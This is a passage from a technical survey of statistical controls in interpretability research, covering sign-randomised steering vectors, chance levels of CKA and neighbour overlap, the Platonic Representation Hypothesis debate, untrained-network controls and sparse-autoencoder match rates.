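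The effect is also an imprecise way to identify a direction. Isotropic vectors produced 26% of the real vector's effect on average. Across all three families, vectors with a cosine of about 0.30 to the real vector (an angle of about 73 degrees) produced 73% of its effect. Two concept vectors that change the same behaviour by similar amounts may therefore be far from parallel. These averages pool families that differ in more than their cosines, and they come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

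Exchangeability is also doubtful here, because the positive answer in all 128 pairs begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". The difference between those words alone could give the pairs a common direction, even if the model had no representation of sycophancy. Passing a test against the sign-randomised family would therefore not have shown that the vector represents resistance to sycophancy.

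Luo and colleagues also required the vector to help on the items where it worked least well, and it failed this test against all three families. To check whether any vector could pass all the tests, they later tried one that makes a model continue English text in French. It passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but neither pass held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a small departure from exchangeability.

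### How much of a direction survives random signs

Luo and colleagues use a quantity they call A to explain why random signs preserve so much of the original direction. Let d₁, …, d_n be the differences within the n pairs, let v be the direction of their average, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·v be the part of each difference along v. A sign-randomised vector is the average of εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

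1. Its component along v is the average of εᵢpᵢ. The signs are independent, so this has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square.
2. Its total length is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n, by the same argument.
3. The cosine with v is the component divided by the length, and √n cancels.

The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore approximately

A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(|dᵢ|).

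A² is the share of the differences' total squared length that lies along their mean direction. For the Qwen3-14B vector, A is 0.606, so this share is 37%. The predicted standard deviation, also 0.606, is close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison for three sets of pairs at seven layers each, all in Qwen models. The measured standard deviations ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and their correlation with A was 0.98. Because √n cancels, collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the standard deviations.

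This leakage of the real direction into the null reduces the test's power, because the test then compares the real direction with many near-copies of itself. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the direction is unrelated to the concept. The test is still valid, because validity concerns the false-positive rate when the null hypothesis is true. If the members of each pair are exchangeable, the observed signs are one of 2ⁿ equally likely arrangements, however closely the other arrangements resemble them.

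The same problem arises when the statistic is an overlap. Suppose the refusal direction has a cosine of 0.50 with the flattery direction, and the sign-randomised flattery directions are spread as in *SteerCheck*, where the 95th percentile of their cosines with the real flattery direction is 0.875. This alignment alone would give one in twenty of them a cosine above 0.44 (0.875 × 0.50) with refusal, so a substantial real overlap of 0.50 would be only slightly above the 95th percentile of the sign-randomised values.

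In the extreme case, all the flattery differences are identical and A is 1. Every sign-randomised direction is then either the real direction or its exact opposite. About half of them tie with the observed cosine, so the p-value is about 0.5 even though the concept is perfectly consistent. Random signs make the differences cancel, which shortens their average, but the cosine ignores length. The dot product of the refusal direction with the unscaled average takes length into account, and only the real signs give its maximum value. However, it tests the weaker claim that the flattery pairs differ at all along the refusal direction, so a researcher would need to report the cosine alongside it as the effect size.

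Another option is to use equal numbers of positive and negative signs, as Luo and colleagues did in their French experiment, with eight of each in every block of 16 pairs. The part shared by all the differences then cancels exactly, which reduces the leakage. But the real arrangement has only positive signs, so it is not one of the balanced arrangements. We can therefore no longer assume that it is equally likely to have any rank, and the p-value is only approximate. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines between the null directions and the real one with any such test. Both can be computed from the stored activations alone.

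## Comparing two networks on the same inputs

The tests so far compare directions in the same space. Two separately trained networks don't share a space, even if both use 4,096 dimensions. If we rotated every activation in a network and adjusted the weights to match, the network would compute the same outputs, but all its directions would change. Training can end at many such rotated versions, so a cosine near zero between two networks' refusal directions doesn't show that the networks represent refusal differently.

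If both networks process the same n inputs, a direction v in either network assigns one number to each input. That number is the dot product of v with that network's activation on the input. The n numbers form a vector in a "sample space" with one axis per input, where researchers can compare directions from both networks.

### Three measures of agreement

Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted.

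Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the principal angles between the subspaces that the columns of X and Y span in sample space. The cosines of these angles are the canonical correlations. The largest is the highest correlation between any direction in one network and any direction in the other. CCA ignores variance, so a direction along which the activations barely vary counts as much as the leading principal component. A variant called SVCCA therefore reduces each table to its leading components before applying CCA.

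Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between inputs. The entry in row i and column j of XXᵀ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, and CKA measures how well this table matches YYᵀ:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is a variance-weighted relative of the overlap score. If both tables have k principal components with equal variances, it is exactly the mean squared cosine of the principal angles in sample space. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either network's activations leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not.

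Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares which inputs are closest to each other in each network, ignoring their exact distances. For each input, one finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculates the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

### What independent noise scores

The table gives the values of the three measures for independent noise with 512 coordinates per network and 2,048 inputs.

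| Measure | Value for independent noise |
|---|---|
| Largest canonical correlation | 0.87 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA | 0.20 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.005 |

The CCA values follow from the edge formula for random subspaces, with the number of inputs, n, in place of the network's dimension. Each table spans a randomly oriented 512-dimensional subspace of the sample space. Centring removes one dimension from the sample space, so two subspaces whose dimensions sum to more than n − 1 must intersect, and some correlations are exactly 1. With 1,024 inputs, two 768-dimensional tables of full rank have at least 513 perfect canonical correlations, whatever the networks compute.

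A simple safeguard is to find the canonical directions on some inputs and correlate their values on others. If the directions are found on 1,024 of the 2,048 inputs, the noise gives a perfect correlation on that half but typically only about 0.03 on the other half.

For CKA, Gröger and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY/(n − 1). If the coordinates are independent with unit variance, each entry has an expected value of zero and a variance of 1/(n − 1). The matrix has one entry for every pair of coordinates, so for widths d₁ and d₂ the expected sum of its squared entries, which they call the interaction energy, is

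d₁d₂/(n − 1).

In the example this is 128, and doubling both widths would quadruple it. The denominator of CKA at first grows only in proportion to the width, so the chance level of CKA rises roughly as d/n.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of linear CKA when one randomly re-pairs the inputs:

expected CKA = √(PR₁ · PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two samples. For isotropic noise with 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs, each ratio is about 819, so the expected CKA is 0.80. If both ratios were 15, it would be 0.015. Although anisotropy raises the chance overlap of directions within one network, it lowers the average chance level here, because the dominant patterns of the two networks fall on unrelated inputs after random re-pairing. But CKA between very anisotropic networks depends on only a few directions,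 so a high value may reflect a single property of the inputs, such as their length.

Width also inflates CKA when two networks are related. Gröger and colleagues consider two Gaussian representations that share part of their signal and have a true CKA of ρ². At a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, however small ρ is, because independent activations in very high dimensions are nearly orthogonal and equally long, so both similarity matrices approach the identity matrix. With a true CKA of 0.25 and four times as many coordinates as inputs, the measured value would be about 0.85.

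Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two networks are unrelated, an input's k neighbours in one are a random draw from the n − 1 other inputs, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected overlap is 0.0098.

### Searching over layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond. They usually compute the similarity for every pair of layers and report the maximum, which rises with the number of pairs even if the networks are unrelated. If the chance scores were independent and Gaussian, the expected maximum would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for two 12-layer networks (144 pairs) and about 3.2 for networks with 24 and 32 layers (768 pairs). Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual increase is smaller, but comparing deeper networks still gives more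 chances for a high score. Deeper networks are often wider too, which raises the chance score for each pair.

As with other searches, the remedy is to repeat the search in the null model. Gröger and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and record the maximum.
2. Draw one random permutation of the inputs and apply it to every layer of the second network.
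3. Recompute all the similarities and record their maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones.

Using a separate permutation for each layer would make the chance scores more independent than they are. Correcting the score for each pair of layers and then taking the maximum is not enough either. In simulations with up to 128 layers of pure noise per network, the resulting maximum still rose with depth, while the procedure above removed the increase.

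The shuffled maxima give an add-one p-value, and they also give a calibrated score. Let τ be the 95th percentile of the shuffled and real values together. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

calibrated score = (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

For example, an observed CKA of 0.30 with τ = 0.21 becomes (0.30 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about 0.11. A score of zero means the similarity is not significant at the 5% level, and identical representations still score 1. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 permutations. These take little compute for CKA and neighbour overlap, because one can compute the similarities or neighbours within each network once and only relabel them after each shuffle.

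### From the Platonic to the Aristotelian hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network is trained on images and another on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence was that the nearest neighbours of each image–caption pair overlapped more between language and vision models when the language model was stronger. Later studies reported a similar trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA).

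Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with their calibration. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia and compared 12 language models from three families with 17 vision models from five, for a total of 204 pairs. The ratio of coordinates to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level of CKA could vary widely. For each pair they took the maximum over layers, calibrated it, and correlated the result with the language model's capability.

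| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes similarity (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper that proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis concludes that the apparent global convergence came largely from width and depth. Its hypothesis is that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods instead. The calibrated correlation for linear CKA is weaker, at 0.45. Because the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models, this value is compatible with a moderate trend or with none.

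The researchers say that their hypothesis "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. Two networks that agree on the whole geometry would also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on the whole geometry. The result is also about the trend in similarity, not whether similarity exists. Similarity was significant for all 204 pairs under both CKA and neighbour overlap, mostly at the lowest p-value possible with 500 permutations.

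They also argue that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which responds only to the closest inputs, fell to about zero after calibration. This test is weak because the raw values were near 1, as happens when the kernel treats almost every input as similar only to itself. Such a kernel leaves little information about distances to compare.

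A September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues), tests the role of distance more directly. It points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these properties, the paper adds a measure that ignores distances but is meant to be global. The measure takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that the two trees share.

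On the same 204 pairs, calibrated tree overlap also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. then gave less weight to shared neighbours and links whose lengths differed between the networks. With a tolerant weighting, neighbour overlap kept 86% of its value and tree overlap 83%. With a weighting under which a 10% difference in length removes about 60% of a link's weight, they kept 39% and 35% respectively. A stricter criterion inevitably lowers overlap to some extent, so it is more informative that the trend with capability also weakened at both scales. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

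### Is global convergence ruled out?

Shi and colleagues dispute both conclusions. They prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their measurements, these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap is mostly another measure of local agreement. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues did not establish a trend in their overlap with model size.

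The objection to the CKA result concerns taking the maximum over layers. The chance level of CKA depends on the participation ratio, so it differs between layers. The threshold for the maximum tends to follow the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best layer scores 0.20, while another layer has a chance level of 0.15. The calibrated score is (0.20 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.06. In a larger model, the best layer scores 0.25, but the other layer's chance level is 0.22, so the calibrated score is only about 0.04. It falls even though the best layer's score rises, because the chance level of the other layer rises more.

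Shi and colleagues tested this explanation on four families of language models. The trends in the table are rank correlations between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Raw maximum over layers | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that the question of global convergence "remains open".

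This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as evidence against global convergence, but it doesn't establish convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each, so no trend within them can be statistically significant. The trends also depend on preprocessing. In BLOOMZ's middle layer, omitting a step that clips extreme values changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour-overlap trend from 0.84 to −0.92. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum didn't restore the trend in LLaMA-1, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

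The two studies' results also differ for unbiased CKA, whose average chance level is zero in every layer. Calibration should therefore change it little. Calibration shifted the trends in Shi and colleagues' data by at most 0.06, but in Gröger and colleagues' data it lowered the correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. One study measured trends within families and the other across all pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

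The maximum-statistic correction still limits false positives after a search over layers, but the calibrated maximum is less suitable as an effect size when the layers have different chance levels. To compare models, a researcher can choose the layers in advance, or select them on one set of inputs and measure similarity on another.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) defends global convergence on theoretical grounds. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing. Balestriero and LeCun prove that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation, which preserves all distances. The proof assumes that every observation identifies the state of the world, that the networks' training pairs relate the same states,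 and that training reaches an optimum that is unique up to rotation.

Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, because they learn from a passage and its continuation rather than from two descriptions of one scene. Balestriero and LeCun predict that such models align only partly with vision models. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, their 109-million-parameter text JEPA had a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with the vision model DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B. This supports their account of how training affects alignment, but neighbour overlap can't show that the full geometry agrees.

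### How the inputs affect the score

The number of inputs also determines what neighbour overlap measures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models drops as the dataset grows if k stays fixed. With k = 10, Shi and colleagues measured a fall from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The chance level fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about 2 to 14 times chance. Neither change means that the models became more or less alike. In a larger dataset, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the original input, so agreeing on them requires finer distinctions. The overlap was nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of images, so papers should report both k and the number of images.

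The choice of captions also affects the result. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. On detailed, human-written captions, neighbour overlap had a correlation of 0.66 with performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both before and after calibration. On short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation before calibration was 0.46. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation on them only to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

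Herbst and colleagues also show why overlap should be compared with more than the chance level. On the Wikipedia data, the best pair of layers in DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B had an overlap of 0.143, about 15 times chance. The best pair of layers in two vision models reached 0.538. The agreement between vision and language is therefore real but much weaker than the agreement between two models of the same kind. It may also involve only a small part of each model's activation space, since about 100 principal components of the language model's activations were enough to preserve most of the agreement.

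A single caption is an incomplete description of an image, and this lowers the measured similarity. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates this effect from real disagreement by using several captions per image. If the differences between captions are independent noise,

measured CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability,

where each reliability is at most 1 and rises as one averages over more observations. For 5,000 video clips, a prediction from two captions matched the CKA measured with averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004.

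Correcting for caption noise can change which model appears most aligned. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a higher raw CKA than every 7-billion-parameter language model tested, but on the video data it fell behind the Pythia models after the correction. Its raw advantage came partly from representing different captions of the same scene consistently. A permutation null can't detect this problem, because shuffling the pairs accounts for chance similarity but not for similarity hidden by noisy captions.

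### A null hypothesis that almost any two networks reject

Shuffling the inputs of one network tests the hypothesis that the two networks have no relationship, but networks that process the same inputs almost always have some relationship. For example, a vision model might separate maps from photographs, and a language model might separate captions that mention maps from those that don't. With enough inputs, that agreement alone is sufficient to reject the null hypothesis. So it is unsurprising that all 204 vision–language pairs were significant, as were all 143 video–text pairs that You and colleagues tested. A low p-value is evidence against chance pairing, but not evidence that two networks share a particular concept or that training made them converge.

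Researchers can make the test more specific by permuting images only within categories such as maps, portraits and buildings. The null distribution then keeps any agreement about the categories, so a score above it is evidence that the networks also agree on finer differences. This stricter test may matter in practice because Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree on coarse distinctions almost as much as models of the same kind do, but fall short of that level on the fine ordering within a class.

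Another approach is to remove similarity that is already present in the inputs. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will probably have similar activations in any network, trained or not. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this with ResNets, a type of image classifier, in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding different noise to every weight of a trained network. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. With so few images, width inflation may account for part of the 0.99. But a pairing shuffle corrects only for that part, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between the networks that comes from the images.

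Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs. Those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no groups of similar examples for the networks to preserve, so the result may not hold for real images or text.

The correction by Cui and colleagues has three steps:

1. Compute the table of similarities between the raw inputs, K₀, and the corresponding table for each network, K.
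2. Find the multiple of K₀ that best fits K, and subtract it.
3. Compute CKA from what remains, after removing any negative eigenvalues that the subtraction has created.

In the example, the correction lowers CKA to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned networks, which reverses their order. In a larger test, the researchers checked whether 50 networks trained on small images resembled a network trained on ImageNet more than randomised networks resembled each other. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected this greater resemblance for 0% of the 50 networks when the randomisation added noise and 28% when it shuffled the weights. The corrected version detected it for 100% in both cases. From the fifth block onwards, neither version detected it for more than 4%.

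The correction assumes that a network's similarities are a multiple of the input similarities plus a term unrelated to them. This becomes less plausible in deeper layers, after many nonlinear steps. Subtracting the previous layer's similarities instead of the input similarities improved detection in deep blocks, but it also removes whatever the earlier layers have learned.

For language models, input similarity could mean shared words, equal length or a common topic. Each would give a different K₀, and subtracting one leaves the others in place. The right choice depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that two models share more than a sensitivity to topic, researchers should subtract topic similarity. If the claim is that both models have learned to represent topics, subtracting topic similarity would remove the agreement under study, so researchers should subtract only simpler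 properties, such as shared words.

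## Controls from unrelated concepts, untrained networks and models with a common origin

Two datasets can share wording, length, topic and many other properties, and researchers can rarely list and subtract them all. In a control experiment, they instead run their whole pipeline, from writing prompts to computing overlaps, on concepts or networks that should not show the claimed sharing, and use the results as the null distribution. Any overlap caused by properties the controls share with the real case then counts as chance, so the choice of controls determines which claim the test can support.

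### Matched datasets for unrelated concepts

To test whether refusal and flattery share a direction in one network, researchers could extract directions for a dozen other concepts, such as formality, past tense or the mention of food, and measure how much these overlap with each other. All the directions come from the same anisotropic activations and the same extraction method, so the control overlaps include the effects of both. Nadaf's comparison of persona with style and topic works this way. Such a comparison is fair only if the control datasets resemble the datasets for the concepts being tested.

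Sample size is the easiest property to match. Suppose two concepts have true directions with a cosine of 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions. Each dimension has independent noise of variance σ², and the class means for each concept are 4σ apart. The estimated directions have a cosine of about 0.25 with 512 prompts per class, but about 0.10 with 128. If the tested pair had 512 prompts per class and the controls had 128, the tested pair would look 2.5 times as similar as the controls even if every pair had the same true cosine.

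Prompt format can matter more, because a shared template can align directions by itself. Suppose the positive prompts for every concept begin with a sentence describing the assistant's character, and the negative prompts don't. Each difference of means contains a part due to the concept and a part due to the extra sentence. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, two concepts whose own parts are unrelated still have a cosine of 0.5. Four-dimensional subspaces that share only this template direction would overlap by 0.25, which is 256 times the value under the uniform null in 4,096 dimensions. Controls with the same template also have cosines of about 0.5, so the cosine between refusal and flattery would have to exceed that.

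Using one template for both positive and negative prompts cancels only the template's constant effect. For example, a template that asks the model to adopt a character may still make it respond to any description of character along the same few directions. The controls should therefore use the same template as the tested concepts, even when it appears on both sides of the contrast. If each tested concept has its own neutral prompts, each control should too, because sharing a neutral set raises the cosines.

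A less obvious property to match is the diversity of the contrasts, meaning how many ways each dataset expresses the difference between positive and negative. If all the refusal and flattery prompts use the words "always" and "never", while each control concept has 50 different wordings, only the tested pair will share a direction for those two words. Researchers can check for a mismatch by comparing the participation ratios of the difference vectors and the share of their squared length that lies along their mean. Large differences in either suggest that the controls are poorly matched.

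The number of controls limits how small the p-value can be, even if the tested concepts are exchangeable with the controls. Five controls and two tested concepts form 21 pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. With 20 controls there are 231 pairs, and the minimum is 0.0043. If the claim concerns one fixed direction, such as refusal, only pairs that include it are relevant, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 controls.

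No two concepts are completely unrelated, however. Many may involve emotional tone or the difference between ordinary and unusual text. If the controls share such a general property with the tested pair, the test treats overlap from that property as chance, which is appropriate only if the claim is about something more specific than the property. Researchers should choose the control concepts before seeing any overlaps and publish the full list, since it would be easy to pick a few controls that make almost any pair look closely related.

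### What a randomly initialised network controls for

In a 2009 study, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain with MRI. Because their standard analysis did not correct for the number of places it tested in the brain, it found some that appeared to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. For example, a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of an untrained BERT.

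As a remedy, the paper proposes applying the same method to many randomised copies of the network and comparing the real network's result with theirs. It tests this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

| Task | Randomised network | Result against guessing | Result against the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT with all weights reinitialised | Every layer is far above chance | No layer is significantly better |
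| Parts of speech | BERT with all weights reinitialised | Layers outside the middle also pass | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m with learned embeddings but random blocks | The embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance | The final layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

BERT may still represent sentiment despite the sentiment result. Each probe had only 900 training sentences for 768 coordinates, so noise may have hidden a real difference. A random network also preserves much of the information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" reveal the sentence's sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar explanation for parts of speech, which is that much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

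Shared words can also align concept directions. In a randomly initialised model, the embeddings of different words are nearly perpendicular. A concept's direction is the difference between the average embeddings of its positive and negative prompts, which is a sum of word vectors, each weighted by how much more often the word occurs in the positive prompts. The cosine between two concepts' directions is therefore close to the cosine between their lists of word-frequency differences. If that cosine is 0.4, the directions in the embedding layer of an untrained model will also have a cosine of about 0.4. Extracting both directions from many reinitialised networks accounts for the effects of shared words, the architecture and the extraction method.

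Reinitialised networks lack the anisotropy that develops during training. In *Flag Varieties*, for example, GPT-2's attention heads overlapped more than the uniform null predicts, but only after training. Two unrelated concepts may likewise overlap more in a trained network than in any untrained one. Comparing a real overlap only with untrained networks can therefore overstate sharing, as the uniform null does.

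One solution is to use both unrelated concepts and untrained networks as controls. Suppose refusal and flattery overlap by 0.50 in the trained network, while matched control concepts overlap by 0.35. In untrained networks, the values are 0.20 and 0.05. The tested pair exceeds the controls by 0.15 with or without training, so shared vocabulary could explain the whole excess. If the tested pair and the controls both overlapped by 0.05 in the untrained networks, vocabulary would not be a good explanation.

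Researchers must decide which weights to randomise. Reinitialising all of them removes the learned similarities between words, so any sharing that comes from the learned embeddings counts as a real effect. Randomising only the transformer blocks keeps the embeddings, so the comparison tests what the trained blocks add. In the geography task, random blocks reduced the explained variance from about 45% to 38% by the last layer, while trained blocks increased it slightly. Partially trained checkpoints can show when during training an overlap appears.

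*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends a random rotation of the activations as a null, but this needs care when the statistic is an overlap. Applying the same rotation to the activations for both concepts leaves every principal angle unchanged, so the null distribution is a single value equal to the real overlap. If each concept's activations are rotated separately, the orientations become independent and uniformly random, which reproduces the uniform null.

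The paper calls avoiding such artefacts "a low bar". Its larger concern is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. For instance, if two redundant pathways can each produce a behaviour, two researchers could find different subspaces that are each sufficient for it. Both subspaces could easily pass a comparison with random networks, and low overlap between them would not mean either was wrong.

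### Networks trained on other equations

A network trained on a different task can serve as a stricter control than an untrained one, because it shares the general effects of training. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) use both kinds of control to study physics-informed neural networks. These networks take a position and a time as input and output a physical quantity, such as fluid velocity. Their training penalises violations of a given differential equation. The researchers trained 36 networks, three for each of 12 equations, and asked whether the hidden layers represent the equation's individual terms.

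They first found that a permutation test was useless for this purpose. The test shuffles a physical quantity across the grid of 20,000 points in space and time on which they evaluated each network. The quantities and the activations both vary smoothly across the grid, and shuffling destroys the smoothness, so every concept exceeded its shuffled values by more than five standard deviations.

Smoothness can greatly increase the correlations expected by chance. The researchers searched 512 learned features for the best match to each concept, using 4,000 held-out grid points. If all 4,000 values were independent, the best of 512 unrelated features would typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.05 with the concept. If smoothness left only about 20 independent values, that figure would be about 0.65. A correlation of 0.6 would then look very strong compared with the shuffled values but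 would be unremarkable for two smooth functions.

Patil and colleagues built their null distribution from five untrained networks and the networks trained on other equations. During development they had 18 trained networks, three for each of six equations, so each equation had 15 trained controls and five untrained ones. Each control went through the same pipeline on the same grid, including training its own feature dictionary, and a real result had to exceed the 95th percentile of the control values. Repeating the search for the best feature in every control also corrects for taking the maximum over features.

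The clearest results are for the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow with a diffusion term that smooths out sharp changes. A linear probe on the last hidden layer explained 66% of the variance in this term, while 95% of the control networks stayed below 8%. The researchers then registered five predictions about three new equations before training on them, and all five were correct. In one case, the probe explained 99% of the variance in a diffusion term, compared with 15% for the controls. Networks that failed to solve their equation did not show this structure, which is further evidence that it comes from learning the equation rather than from the architecture or the length of training.

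The 95th percentile is imprecise here because with only 20 controls it lies close to the highest value, and the 15 trained controls aren't independent, since they cover only five equations. The gaps for the diffusion terms are large enough that this doesn't matter, but it could in borderline cases. Reporting the trained and untrained controls separately would also help, because beating the untrained networks shows only an effect of training, and a result must also beat the trained ones to show an effect of training on this particular equation.

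These experiments concern what a layer encodes, but the same design could test a claim about shared directions. If a network represents two terms of an equation along similar directions, researchers could extract the same two terms from networks trained on other equations and compare the cosines. For language models, a comparable control would be a model trained on text without the concept. Training a large model this way would take a lot of compute, but it may be feasible for a small one.

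### The best match among thousands of learned directions

The feature dictionaries in the physics study come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of learned directions,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b,

where each direction d has length one, the weights z can't be negative, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the weights, so that most weights are zero for any one input. The number of directions, m, is usually larger than the dimension of the activation space. Patil and colleagues used 512 directions for 128 coordinates, with about 170 active at a typical point.

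Training starts from random values, so two autoencoders trained on the same activations may learn different directions. A common check is to train with two random seeds and pair each direction in the first dictionary with the most similar one in the second. A pair counts as a match if its cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. The share of matched directions measures how reproducible the dictionary is.

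The chance level for this procedure is the largest of m cosines. If the directions in the second dictionary are uniformly random in d dimensions, and d is large, the best match has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln m / d).

The formula gives slightly high values for realistic sizes, so the table lists more accurate ones. The last two rows are for directions that occupy only part of the space.

| Candidate directions | Dimensions they occupy | Typical cosine of a single pair | Typical cosine of the best match |
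|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 128 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 24,576 | 768 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 24,576 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 24,576 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Chance matches above a threshold of 0.7 are very unlikely if the directions spread over all 768 dimensions. If they occupy only 15, nearly every direction would have a match above 0.7 by chance. Real dictionaries probably lie between these extremes, so their match rates are hard to judge without a control. Larger dictionaries also have higher chance match rates, so comparing dictionaries of different sizes is unfair. Requiring one-to-one matches lowers the chance rate somewhat, because several directions can no longer be matched to the same one.

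Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on the same activations can find the same direction even if the network never learned it. Activations have structure before the network is trained, for example because some tokens are very frequent. Researchers can test for this by training two autoencoders on activations from an untrained copy of the network and measuring how often their directions match. Only matches beyond that rate are evidence that the network learned the shared directions.

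Interpretable features do not rule this out either. Patil and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders fitted to randomly initialised transformers scored as well on standard interpretability metrics as those fitted to trained transformers. A label that describes when a direction is active may therefore reflect patterns in the text that any network would pass on, and this alone could give two dictionaries many directions with the same label.

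### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

Controls become harder to choose when the networks under comparison have a common origin. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the shared weight subspaces they found to convergence, largely regardless of the models' data or initialisation. They extract and test a subspace for each layer separately:

1. Stack the layer's weights from all the models and subtract an average.
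2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the stack and keep the leading components that together reach a chosen share of the variance.
3. Project each model's weights onto these components and add the average back.
4. Test how well the reconstructed model performs.

The largest collections are 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different language task, and about 500 vision transformers downloaded from Hugging Face. For the vision transformers, Kaushik and colleagues kept 16 components. The reconstructed models averaged 94.1% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for the originals. For five models not used to find the subspace, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

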